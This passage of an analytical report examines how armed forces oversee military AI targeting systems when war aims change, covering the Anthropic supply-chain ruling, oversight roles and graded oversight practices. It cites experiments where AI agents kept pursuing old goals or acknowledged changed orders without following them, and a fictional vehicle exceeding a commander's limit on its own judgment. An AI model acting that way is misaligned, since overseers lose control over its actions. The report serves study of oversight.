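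The September ruling also bears on whether a supplier can interfere with a system in use. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. The court still found enough risk because the company trains the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The firm adds that Anthropic later resolved the refusals the court cited. Suppliers have much more control over models they run themselves for customers. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two other Claude models, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone in response. It restored them after the department lifted the restriction on 30 June.

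On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). A week later, 17 former national-security officials supported the request. They complained that the Pentagon reached its "conclusion first" and justified it afterwards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The officials also fear that developers will stop adding safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation.

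The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The court had not ruled by early December. Until it does, the Pentagon can keep removing Anthropic's products from its systems.

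Neither side's preferred contract would have provided a way to catch a change of war aim. Anthropic's two exceptions apply whatever the war is for, which makes them strong as fixed limits, but they would let Claude go on helping to plan strikes for an aim the government had abandoned. A contract for "any lawful use" would also allow this, and it leaves no record of a narrower purpose to compare a new use with.

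### What Congress can ask

In June, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, sent Hegseth six questions about the rewriting of Directive 3000.09 and asked for answers within two weeks. Two mention decision-support systems, which the directive leaves out. He asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire caused by AI targeting recommendations, and which staff would deal with the risks such systems pose to civilians. He also asked whether enemies might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in an allied country so that the country would expel American forces.

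These are good questions about safety, and the deaths at the school in Minab had already shown why the second one matters. But none of them covers what the department does with an approved system when the purpose of a war changes, and a senator's letter can't compel an answer. Congress has more power when it writes conditions into law. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today, but they won't bind the Pentagon unless both chambers pass them and the president signs them or Congress overrides his veto.

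### Who would notice first?

A person can notice that a system's approved purpose no longer matches the war only if they know the current aim and can see what the system is doing, and few people are well placed to do both.

| | Knows the current aim | Sees the system at work | Can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Operator** | Only as far as orders explain it | All day | Usually one recommendation at a time |
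| **Commander's headquarters** | Early, if leaders share it | Through reports and staff | Within its own command |
| **Ministry** | Best placed to know | Mostly through reviews and tests | Across the whole force |
| **Supplier** | Mainly from the news | Little, on classified networks | By refusing a contract or an update |
| **Congress** | By questioning officials | Through hearings and reports | By law or budget, slowly |

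Operators are best placed to notice signs of a problem. A watch officer may see that the software keeps recommending frigates although his new orders concern only mines. For this reason, Goldfarb and Lindsay would give operators more responsibility. But rejecting one frigate does not change the settings, so the next shift will see the same recommendations.

Commanders can change the settings, and they learn of a new aim before operators do. But a commander whose superiors judge him by targets struck may have little reason to question the count. Admiral Cooper's advice in July to stop bombing around the strait suggests that commanders can resist this pressure. He was judging the campaign as a whole, though, and nothing public shows that he or his staff had examined whether Maven's settings still suited it.

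The Pentagon argues, with good reason, that a supplier shouldn't judge whether a strike serves a war's aim. A company knows how its model fails, so its warnings about reliability deserve attention, but it rarely knows what a president wants from an enemy government. Congress has a better right to ask about aims because it pays for the war, but it works too slowly to supervise individual systems. For example, Gallego's two-week deadline was about as long as the July bombing campaign.

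Staff at the commander's headquarters are therefore the most likely to notice in time that a system no longer serves the government's aims, provided that the government has told the commander what those aims now are. If it hasn't, they may keep using a well-supervised system for the wrong purpose. Members of Congress can't fix the system's settings in that case, but they can publicly ask the president what the war is for, which few of his officers can do.

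## Which planning and oversight practices have evidence behind them

Staff at headquarters can notice that a system is serving an abandoned aim only if somebody recorded the system's purpose. Lawyers, engineers and former officials have proposed about a dozen practices to address this and related faults, and the support for them ranges from data on thousands of real incidents to a single opinion article. The practices fall into four grades of evidence. A practice is "tested in operations" if armed forces have used it and somebody has compared the results, and "tested in experiments" if researchers have tried it under controlled conditions. It is "borrowed" if it works in another field, such as aviation, and "only argued for" if its support is reasoning alone. A low grade means that nobody has checked whether the practice works, not that there is evidence it fails.

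### A written purpose with an end

Before a force fields a system, its commander could sign a one-page document linking the war's aim to the uses of AI he has approved. For the invented war, it might look like this.

| Entry | After the order to reopen the strait |
|---|---|
| Aim | Merchant ships can use the strait safely |
| Objective | Clear the mines and stop attacks on ships in the lane |
| Approved uses of AI | The detector points analysts to minelayers; the planner drafts escort schedules |
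| Uses that need new approval | Ranking headquarters, bridges or power stations as targets |
| Stop or review when | 30 ships a day have passed for a month; talks begin; the commander's intent changes; 30 days have gone by |
| Person responsible | The commander's director of operations |

The stopping conditions require officers to explain why they are continuing after a month of safe passage. The page can stay secret, so it doesn't weaken the government's position in negotiations.

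If the government hasn't settled its aim, the commander can write that down too. He would then approve only the uses that make sense under every aim the government is considering, such as missile defence and mine detection, and hold back those whose value depends on which aim it chooses, such as ranking the naval headquarters.

Writing the page takes a few hours of senior officers' time. It also carries political risk, because a written purpose can leak, and investigators can later compare it with what happened. Officers may also fill it with phrases like "restore security", which would make it useless. A commander could check for this by giving the page to two planners separately and asking each to rank the same 20 targets. If their lists differ widely, the page is too vague.

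The case for the page rests mostly on argument rather than evidence. The nearest experiment is the one with simulated share portfolios, in which AI agents drifted from their goal much less when their instructions stated it emphatically. No armed force has published a comparison of operations with and without such a page.

### Giving a machine the commander's intent

A list of approved uses is not enough to guide a machine that works alone for hours. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the machine the commander's intent, as an officer would give it to a subordinate. The proposal is modeled on mission command, in which a leader states the purpose and limits of a mission and lets the people who carry it out choose the method. The Prussian army developed mission command about 150 years ago, and it is now NATO's general philosophy of command.

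Many diplomats and lawyers want "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons, which usually requires that a person can supervise the system and intervene. Hepworth and colleagues object that an enemy can jam the link needed for supervision, and that constant oversight sacrifices the speed the machine was bought for. They want the commander to delegate to the system instead and remain accountable for the result.

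They illustrate this with a fictional scenario in which a soldier is bleeding, aircraft can't reach him, and the commander has an uncrewed ground vehicle.

1. The commander tells the vehicle in ordinary speech what it must achieve, which is to get the soldier to surgery, and adds his priorities and limits.
2. The vehicle offers three routes, with estimates of time, energy use and the risks of detection and breakdown. The commander picks the middle one and puts concealment ahead of speed.
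3. He sets two triggers. The vehicle must report at once if its exposure to detection rises above normal limits, and must notify him with a recommendation if leaving the route would add more than 5% to the journey time.
4. The vehicle repeats the mission and its main limits back to him.
5. On the way, it slows down to raise less dust. This adds 2–3%, so it goes ahead and tells him.
6. A fallen tree then forces a 7% detour. The vehicle reports this, but the message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves it afterwards.

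Numerical limits like the 5% are useful because a person can check whether the machine stayed within them. But the commander never said what the vehicle should do if it couldn't reach him. Hepworth and colleagues treat the detour as good initiative, and most people would agree when a soldier is dying. Still, the vehicle exceeded a limit because it judged that the larger purpose required it, and that is hard to distinguish from objective drift.

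Suppose an armed boat in the invented war loses contact while hunting minelayers, and an hour later the government agrees to a truce. If the boat has the same freedom as the ambulance, it could keep attacking and end the truce that day. The intent given to a weapon should include what to do when contact fails, such as holding fire after 30 minutes without contact. The time and area limits in Directive 3000.09 wouldn't be enough, because a truce can begin while the boat is still well within both.

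The scenario avoids the problem of unclear aims, because nobody disputes that the soldier should live. It is also weak evidence. In 2020, Robert Bunker, writing for the Association of the United States Army, asked whether commander's intent could apply to machines and answered "yes and no". Hepworth and colleagues change the answer to "yes", based on their review of research and a story they wrote. They acknowledge that researchers have measured shared understanding only on the human side, and that machines' understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined".

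In experiments with customer-service agents, some models acknowledged a changed request and still failed to carry it out, so repeating the order back is a weaker check for a machine than for an officer. A commander would learn more by giving the machine ten difficult cases before it leaves, such as "you see a minelayer flying a white flag", and comparing its answers with his own. The force would still have to train, test and certify the machine months before the operation, which makes this one of the more expensive practices.

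### When the aim changes during use

A force already using AI systems could start a review whenever its commander's intent changes. A named officer would check the ranking weights, alert rules, prompts and measures of success, as well as any queued strikes that staff proposed under the old aim. Trump's stated purposes in the war with Iran shifted about six times between early March and late August. If five people had spent a day on each review, the reviews would have taken about 30 working days of staff time over almost six months.

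Deciding what counts as a change is difficult, since a staff can't reset its software after every remark a president makes. One solution is to let any officer ask whether the objective has changed and require the commander to answer in writing within a day. A "no" would be useful too, because it would let the staff carry on and leave a record of who decided.

A review needn't stop operations either. Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum of September 2026 lets officials grant conditional or time-limited approvals while longer paperwork continues, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. When an aim changes, commanders could similarly keep a ranking program running for 72 hours while staff check it. Its approval would then lapse unless somebody renewed it.

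Experiments offer better evidence that such reviews are needed than that they work. Some models kept pursuing their old goal after researchers rewrote the instructions, so somebody has to check for this. Nobody has tested whether a busy staff would catch it.

### Reasons for saying no

Officers who reject a recommendation could record why, choosing from a short list: wrong object, old intelligence, too much danger to civilians, or lawful but no longer useful. These reasons would be more informative than an approval rate. For example, if "no longer useful" rises from 2% of rejections to 30% in a week, the system's settings probably no longer match the current aim. At 20 seconds each, recording 100 rejections a day would take about half an hour in total across the staff.

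The counter-drone memorandum requires written reasons for refusals in order to discourage them, and a careless version of the rule could also discourage refusals in targeting. If only refusals need a reason, a tired officer can save time by approving. The force should therefore also ask for reasons for a random sample of approvals.

*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) provides some experimental support for this. Participants made fewer automation bias errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Planted errors would show whether the officers were really checking. Airports already do this by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-rays of real bags and recording which ones the screeners miss.

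### A limit on recommendations per reviewer

Recording the reasons for a decision does little good if officers have no time to think it through. A force could guarantee each reviewer a minimum time, say ten minutes, for every recommendation. Twenty reviewers could then handle up to 120 recommendations an hour. Reaching the 1,000 decisions an hour that Army leaders hope for would take about 167 reviewers on duty at once.

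Forces rarely strike fast enough to make that prohibitive. After the first day of the war with Iran, American forces struck about 420 targets a day until day 13. Twenty reviewers spending ten minutes on each target could have covered a day's strikes in three and a half hours, or in seven hours if they had rejected half the targets they reviewed. The limit would be a bigger drawback when a target is about to drive away, and a force would have to exempt defences against incoming missiles.

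A reviewer can sometimes find a serious error in ten minutes. Hudson (2026) points out in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that the school at Minab had a public website with photographs of its students. A reviewer might have found the site by searching for it, but would have needed a reason to search.

The idea comes from fields such as air traffic control, where managers limit the number of aircraft in one controller's sector. Nobody has established the right limit for targeting. It would surely differ between a warship at sea, which takes a few seconds to recognise, and a building in a town.

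### Did the strikes help?

Under American doctrine, analysts ask after a strike whether the target was damaged, whether it still works, and how the strike affected the larger system it belonged to. In the invented war, they might report that a missile boat burned, that it can't launch its missiles, and that the enemy has lost a tenth of its missile boats. They couldn't tell from these answers alone whether any tankers were sailing.

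To assess how strikes affect the aim, the staff need to ask a fourth question and make a forecast. Before striking three stores of mines, they might write that traffic should rise from 10 tankers a day to 16 within two weeks. If it reaches only 11, they should doubt their theory before choosing the next three stores. Writing the forecast first also stops them from later picking whichever measure looks best.

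Traffic can rise for other reasons, such as a cut in insurance rates. If a force has 12 equally urgent stores to strike and enough aircraft for six this week, it could choose the first six at random and compare traffic on the routes near each group. This adds no delay, since the force couldn't have struck all 12 this week anyway. But with so few sites, the comparison would detect only a large effect.

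The Vietnam hamlet studies are the best evidence that this kind of assessment can reveal a failing method, but they came decades too late to change how the war was fought. A wartime version would need analysts and surveillance aircraft that commanders would rather use to find new targets.

### Assumptions that nobody challenged

Assessment of civilian harm has a longer record. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents and found that misidentification had caused half of all civilian-harm incidents in Afghanistan. In those cases the attackers believed they had a lawful target, and a smaller bomb might have reduced the damage but wouldn't have corrected that mistake.

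Crootof attributes two strikes in Afghanistan to confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence as support for what one already believes. An attack on a medical facility in 2015 killed at least 42 people, and a strike in August 2021 killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Both times, the operators took ambiguous information as proof that their targets were legitimate.

The military also had untested beliefs. Larry Lewis, who has studied civilian casualties in several wars, told AI Magazine (2021) that he went to battlefields to collect data that could challenge common assumptions. According to the magazine, false assumptions led the military to say repeatedly that it didn't need help, even while civilian casualties were rising. In CSIS's *Improving Civilian Protection in Conflict*, a discussion held 20 years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, a speaker complained that nobody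 in the department was analysing overall trends in civilian protection.

The experts Crootof cites also found that special operations missions succeeded more often as their rate of civilian harm fell. This is evidence against the belief that a force must give up success to protect civilians. It doesn't prove that protecting civilians makes missions succeed, because better intelligence may have caused both improvements.

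### The programme the Pentagon built and cut

The Pentagon began trying to act on such findings in Trump's first term, when Defense Secretary James Mattis ordered a review of civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria, according to CERL (2025), a centre on ethics and the rule of law at the University of Pennsylvania. The effort became the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme in August 2022, with a plan of 133 actions.

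The programme placed staff in the regional commands, where they studied civilian life around possible targets. Some acted as a "red team", a group assigned to argue against a plan, and challenged proposed strikes, according to ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed*. A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence handled training, research and data. It gave basic training to 212 people from the commands, the intelligence agencies and the State Department, according to *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026).

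The programme had problems before it was cut. The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that 15 parts of the department had struggled to hire qualified people, and that the steering committee did not assign offices to lead the plan's actions until December 2024. By February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives and partly completed the other four. A database for tracking civilian harm was on course to open that October.

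The officials who spoke to ProPublica said Hegseth regarded the work as "woke" and at odds with "maximum lethality". Early in 2025 he asked senior commanders to choose between cutting 65% of the staff, keeping one small office in Washington, and closing the programme. Nine chose the 65% cut, the mildest option, and two refused all three. Central Command warned that cuts would increase the risk of misidentifying targets. The Army's acting secretary sided with Hegseth and called the programme redundant. That is partly fair, since the law of war already requires precautions, but the programme's staff were there to question the facts that lawyers are given when they apply that law.

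Hegseth's cuts went well beyond the 65%. The programme shrank from just under 200 people to about two dozen, some of them part-time, and the centre from 40 to nine. Central Command had said it needed at least nine of its 16 staff and was left with one. (The officials who described the Minab inquiry to Bloomberg put the original team at ten.) The department also stopped funding the database, which could have helped to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. In May 2026, the commander of the war with Iran said that the United States had no means of corroborating such reports, according to The Intercept (2026).

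The inspector general concluded that the department may not be complying with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have. The under secretary for policy disagreed that he needed a plan to comply. Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* reports that Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told the Army's leader that he was breaking the law, and that the Pentagon had asked Congress in May 2025 to repeal part of that law. Just Security notes concerns about the political independence of the inspector general's office since its previous head was suddenly dismissed, and a former official at the centre told The Intercept that the office's report was a "whitewash".

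In April 2026 Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, proposed restarting the programme with 70 full-time staff. The commanders Hegseth had polled supported this. Before the cuts, all the department's civilian protection work cost around $80 million a year, or about 3.5% of the $2.3 billion it has requested for Maven and its companion system.

Nobody has measured how many lives the programme saved. The inspector general assessed whether the department had carried out the plan, not whether the plan worked. The Pentagon counted 153 civilians killed by American operations in 2025, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). That count excludes people killed in strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. ProPublica gives the same figure for the bombing of Yemen that spring, with most of the deaths caused by two strikes.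 Two strikes are too few to show what effect the cuts had. The commanders' support is better evidence, because they had to live with any delays the staff caused and still wanted to keep the staff.

### Building the checks into the software

Lewis wants AI to do some of this questioning. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) write that the debate about AI in war has mostly been about keeping it from attacking indiscriminately, and they ask how armed forces could use it to protect civilians. CNA (2022), the research organisation that published their work, says discussions of AI have relatively neglected an attacker's duty to take precautions.

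CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* (2023) gives examples of the tools this would require. One would warn a drone crew if a civilian car had taken the place of the vehicle they were following while they were looking elsewhere. Another would recognise a red cross or red crescent and alert the operator. Crews are more likely to miss these symbols now because modern sensors rely on infrared, in which coloured markings are harder to see.

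A tool of this kind searches for reasons not to strike, so it works against confirmation bias. Its mistakes also do less harm than those of a target detector. If it wrongly reports a red cross, an officer loses a few minutes, though he will start to ignore it if it raises false alarms all day. It can also miss the errors it is meant to catch. A checker that used the same old record as the targeting staff at Minab would have made the same mistake. Nor does it detect when striking a correctly identified target no longer serves the war aim.

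Some officials say that software already does this job. A defence official called Maven a "better layer of protection" for civilians, according to The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War*, and the civilian-protection centre has developed an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. There is little public evidence that such tools work. Only one person familiar with the work has said that the functions Palantir added after Minab have caught some anomalies. Shabibi found no sign that early Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia, but the early algorithms were built to find targets, so this hardly tests Lewis's idea. A proper test would plant outdated records and swapped vehicles in an exercise and compare how many errors staff caught with the checker, with a human red team, and with neither.

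### A pause after grave harm

Hudson wants Congress to go further. Under his proposed rule, if there were credible evidence of grave civilian harm, the force would temporarily stop using the AI system involved for comparable missions, independent reviewers would examine the data and the approval process, and the government would publicly explain what part the system had played. He borrows the idea from software engineering, where some companies set an "error budget" for a service. When failures exceed it, engineers stop releasing new versions until they have understood and fixed the problem.

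The comparison is a little loose, because an error budget usually stops new releases and leaves the existing service running, while Hudson would switch off the service. The ICRC's milder advice is to retest or suspend military AI systems when concerns arise about their reliability, safety or legality.

Commanders can object that a pause might lead to more deaths than it prevents. Hudson himself writes that Maven supported almost all the American strikes in Iran, so suspending it in "comparable missions" could halt a campaign or send staff back to slower methods that use the same outdated databases. An enemy who knew the rule could invent atrocities or move civilians next to a target to trigger a pause. If the official who praised Maven's protection is right, a pause would also remove a safeguard.

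A narrower rule would address much of this. Suppose a force strikes 400 targets a day, and 100 of them are buildings it knows mainly from records more than a year old. After a disaster like Minab, it could suspend AI-supported strikes on those 100 until someone had checked recent images, and continue with the other 300. It could exempt missile defence. A senior officer outside the operation could have two days to decide whether a report of such a disaster was credible, so that neither the enemy nor the commander under suspicion could decide whether strikes were suspended.

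Such an officer would need staff and data to judge the reports, and staff and data are largely what Hegseth cut. Independent reviewers would also be hard to find, given warnings that the Pentagon lacks the people to verify its AI systems. Governments also resist giving a public account. Shabibi reports that after the 2019 raid that killed al-Baghdadi, the Pentagon opened a second review of the strike that maimed the farm worker Barakat, but it never released the results.

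The House version of the next defence bill would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to software that influences planning and target development, but it does not include an automatic pause. A pause may become more likely in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers and Smith is in line to chair the House committee, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). By mid-November, Democrats and allied independents had at least 255 seats in the House and 55 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, which is 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes.

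### How NATO does it

NATO adopted a policy on protecting civilians in 2016, six years before the American plan. Loren Voss, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, described both as part of a worldwide trend in her introduction to the debate *Civilian Harm Mitigation Policies and the Creation of Customary International Law Requirements*. In 2021 the alliance added principles for the use of AI, which closely resemble the Pentagon's. Under the governability principle, allies should use AI for its intended functions and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

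That principle has the same gap as Directive 3000.09. It doesn't cover a ranking program that still promotes warships during talks, because the program is behaving as its designers intended. NATO's rules are also weaker than the American ones in one respect, because Congress wrote the civilian-protection centre into law, whereas NATO relies on its members to apply shared principles through their own orders and budgets. But the American law hasn't prevented the cuts, and the allies have carried on without Washington. *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reports that a multinational group met at NATO headquarters in September 2026 to discuss protecting civilians, and that the United States, which had co-founded the effort, sent no delegation.

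NATO's war in Afghanistan provides some of the best operational evidence that such rules can work. In July 2009 the alliance's commander there, General Stanley McChrystal, restricted air strikes on homes. The UN mission in Afghanistan attributed 828 civilian deaths to the Afghan government and its international allies in 2008, and 596 in 2009, a fall of 28% in a year when troop numbers rose. Other things also changed that year, and the order took effect only halfway through it. The order applied regardless of the war's aims, which was useful because those aims shifted more than once.

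### The practices graded

Several of these practices would take a staff only hours, so a force could adopt them before anyone has proved that they work. The more demanding ones need better evidence, much of which armed forces could gather in exercises.

| Practice | Fault it addresses | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written link from aim to AI use, with stopping conditions | Settings that serve a purpose nobody chose; strikes that continue by default | Hours of senior time; some political exposure | Mostly argued for; one related experiment with AI agents |
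| Commander's intent for machines | A system out of contact that misreads its purpose | High: development, testing and training | Borrowed from the command of people; for machines, only argued for |
| Mission envelopes and expiry dates for tests | Test results used outside their conditions | Moderate: testers' time | Borrowed from automated driving and medical devices |
| Review when the aim changes | Outdated weights, prompts and queues | Low: a few working days per change | Argued for; experiments show the need |
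| Recorded reasons, with planted errors | Approval without checking; unnoticed changes of aim | Low: under an hour a day | Some experiments on accountability; planted errors borrowed from airport security |
| Limit on recommendations per reviewer | No time to refuse | Low at recent strike rates; high for fleeting targets | Borrowed from air traffic control; right limit unknown |
| Asking a model the same question several times | One confident answer that hides disagreement | Very low | Tested in experiments, for revealing disagreement |
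| Forecast and assessment of each strike's effect on the aim | Target counts that replace the aim | Moderate: analysts and surveillance | Tested on Vietnam's records, long afterwards |
| Civilian-harm staff and red teams | Unchallenged assumptions about targets | About $80 million a year in the United States | Operational data on the fault; commanders' support; effect on deaths unmeasured |
| Restrictions on strikes near civilians | Civilian deaths under any aim | Some lost targets | Tested in operations in Afghanistan, without a control group |
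| Software that looks for reasons not to strike | Swapped vehicles, missed symbols, old records | Moderate: development and false alarms | Argued for; one anonymous report of success |
| Pause, independent audit and public account | The same error repeated | High if broad, moderate if narrow | Borrowed from software engineering; untested in war |
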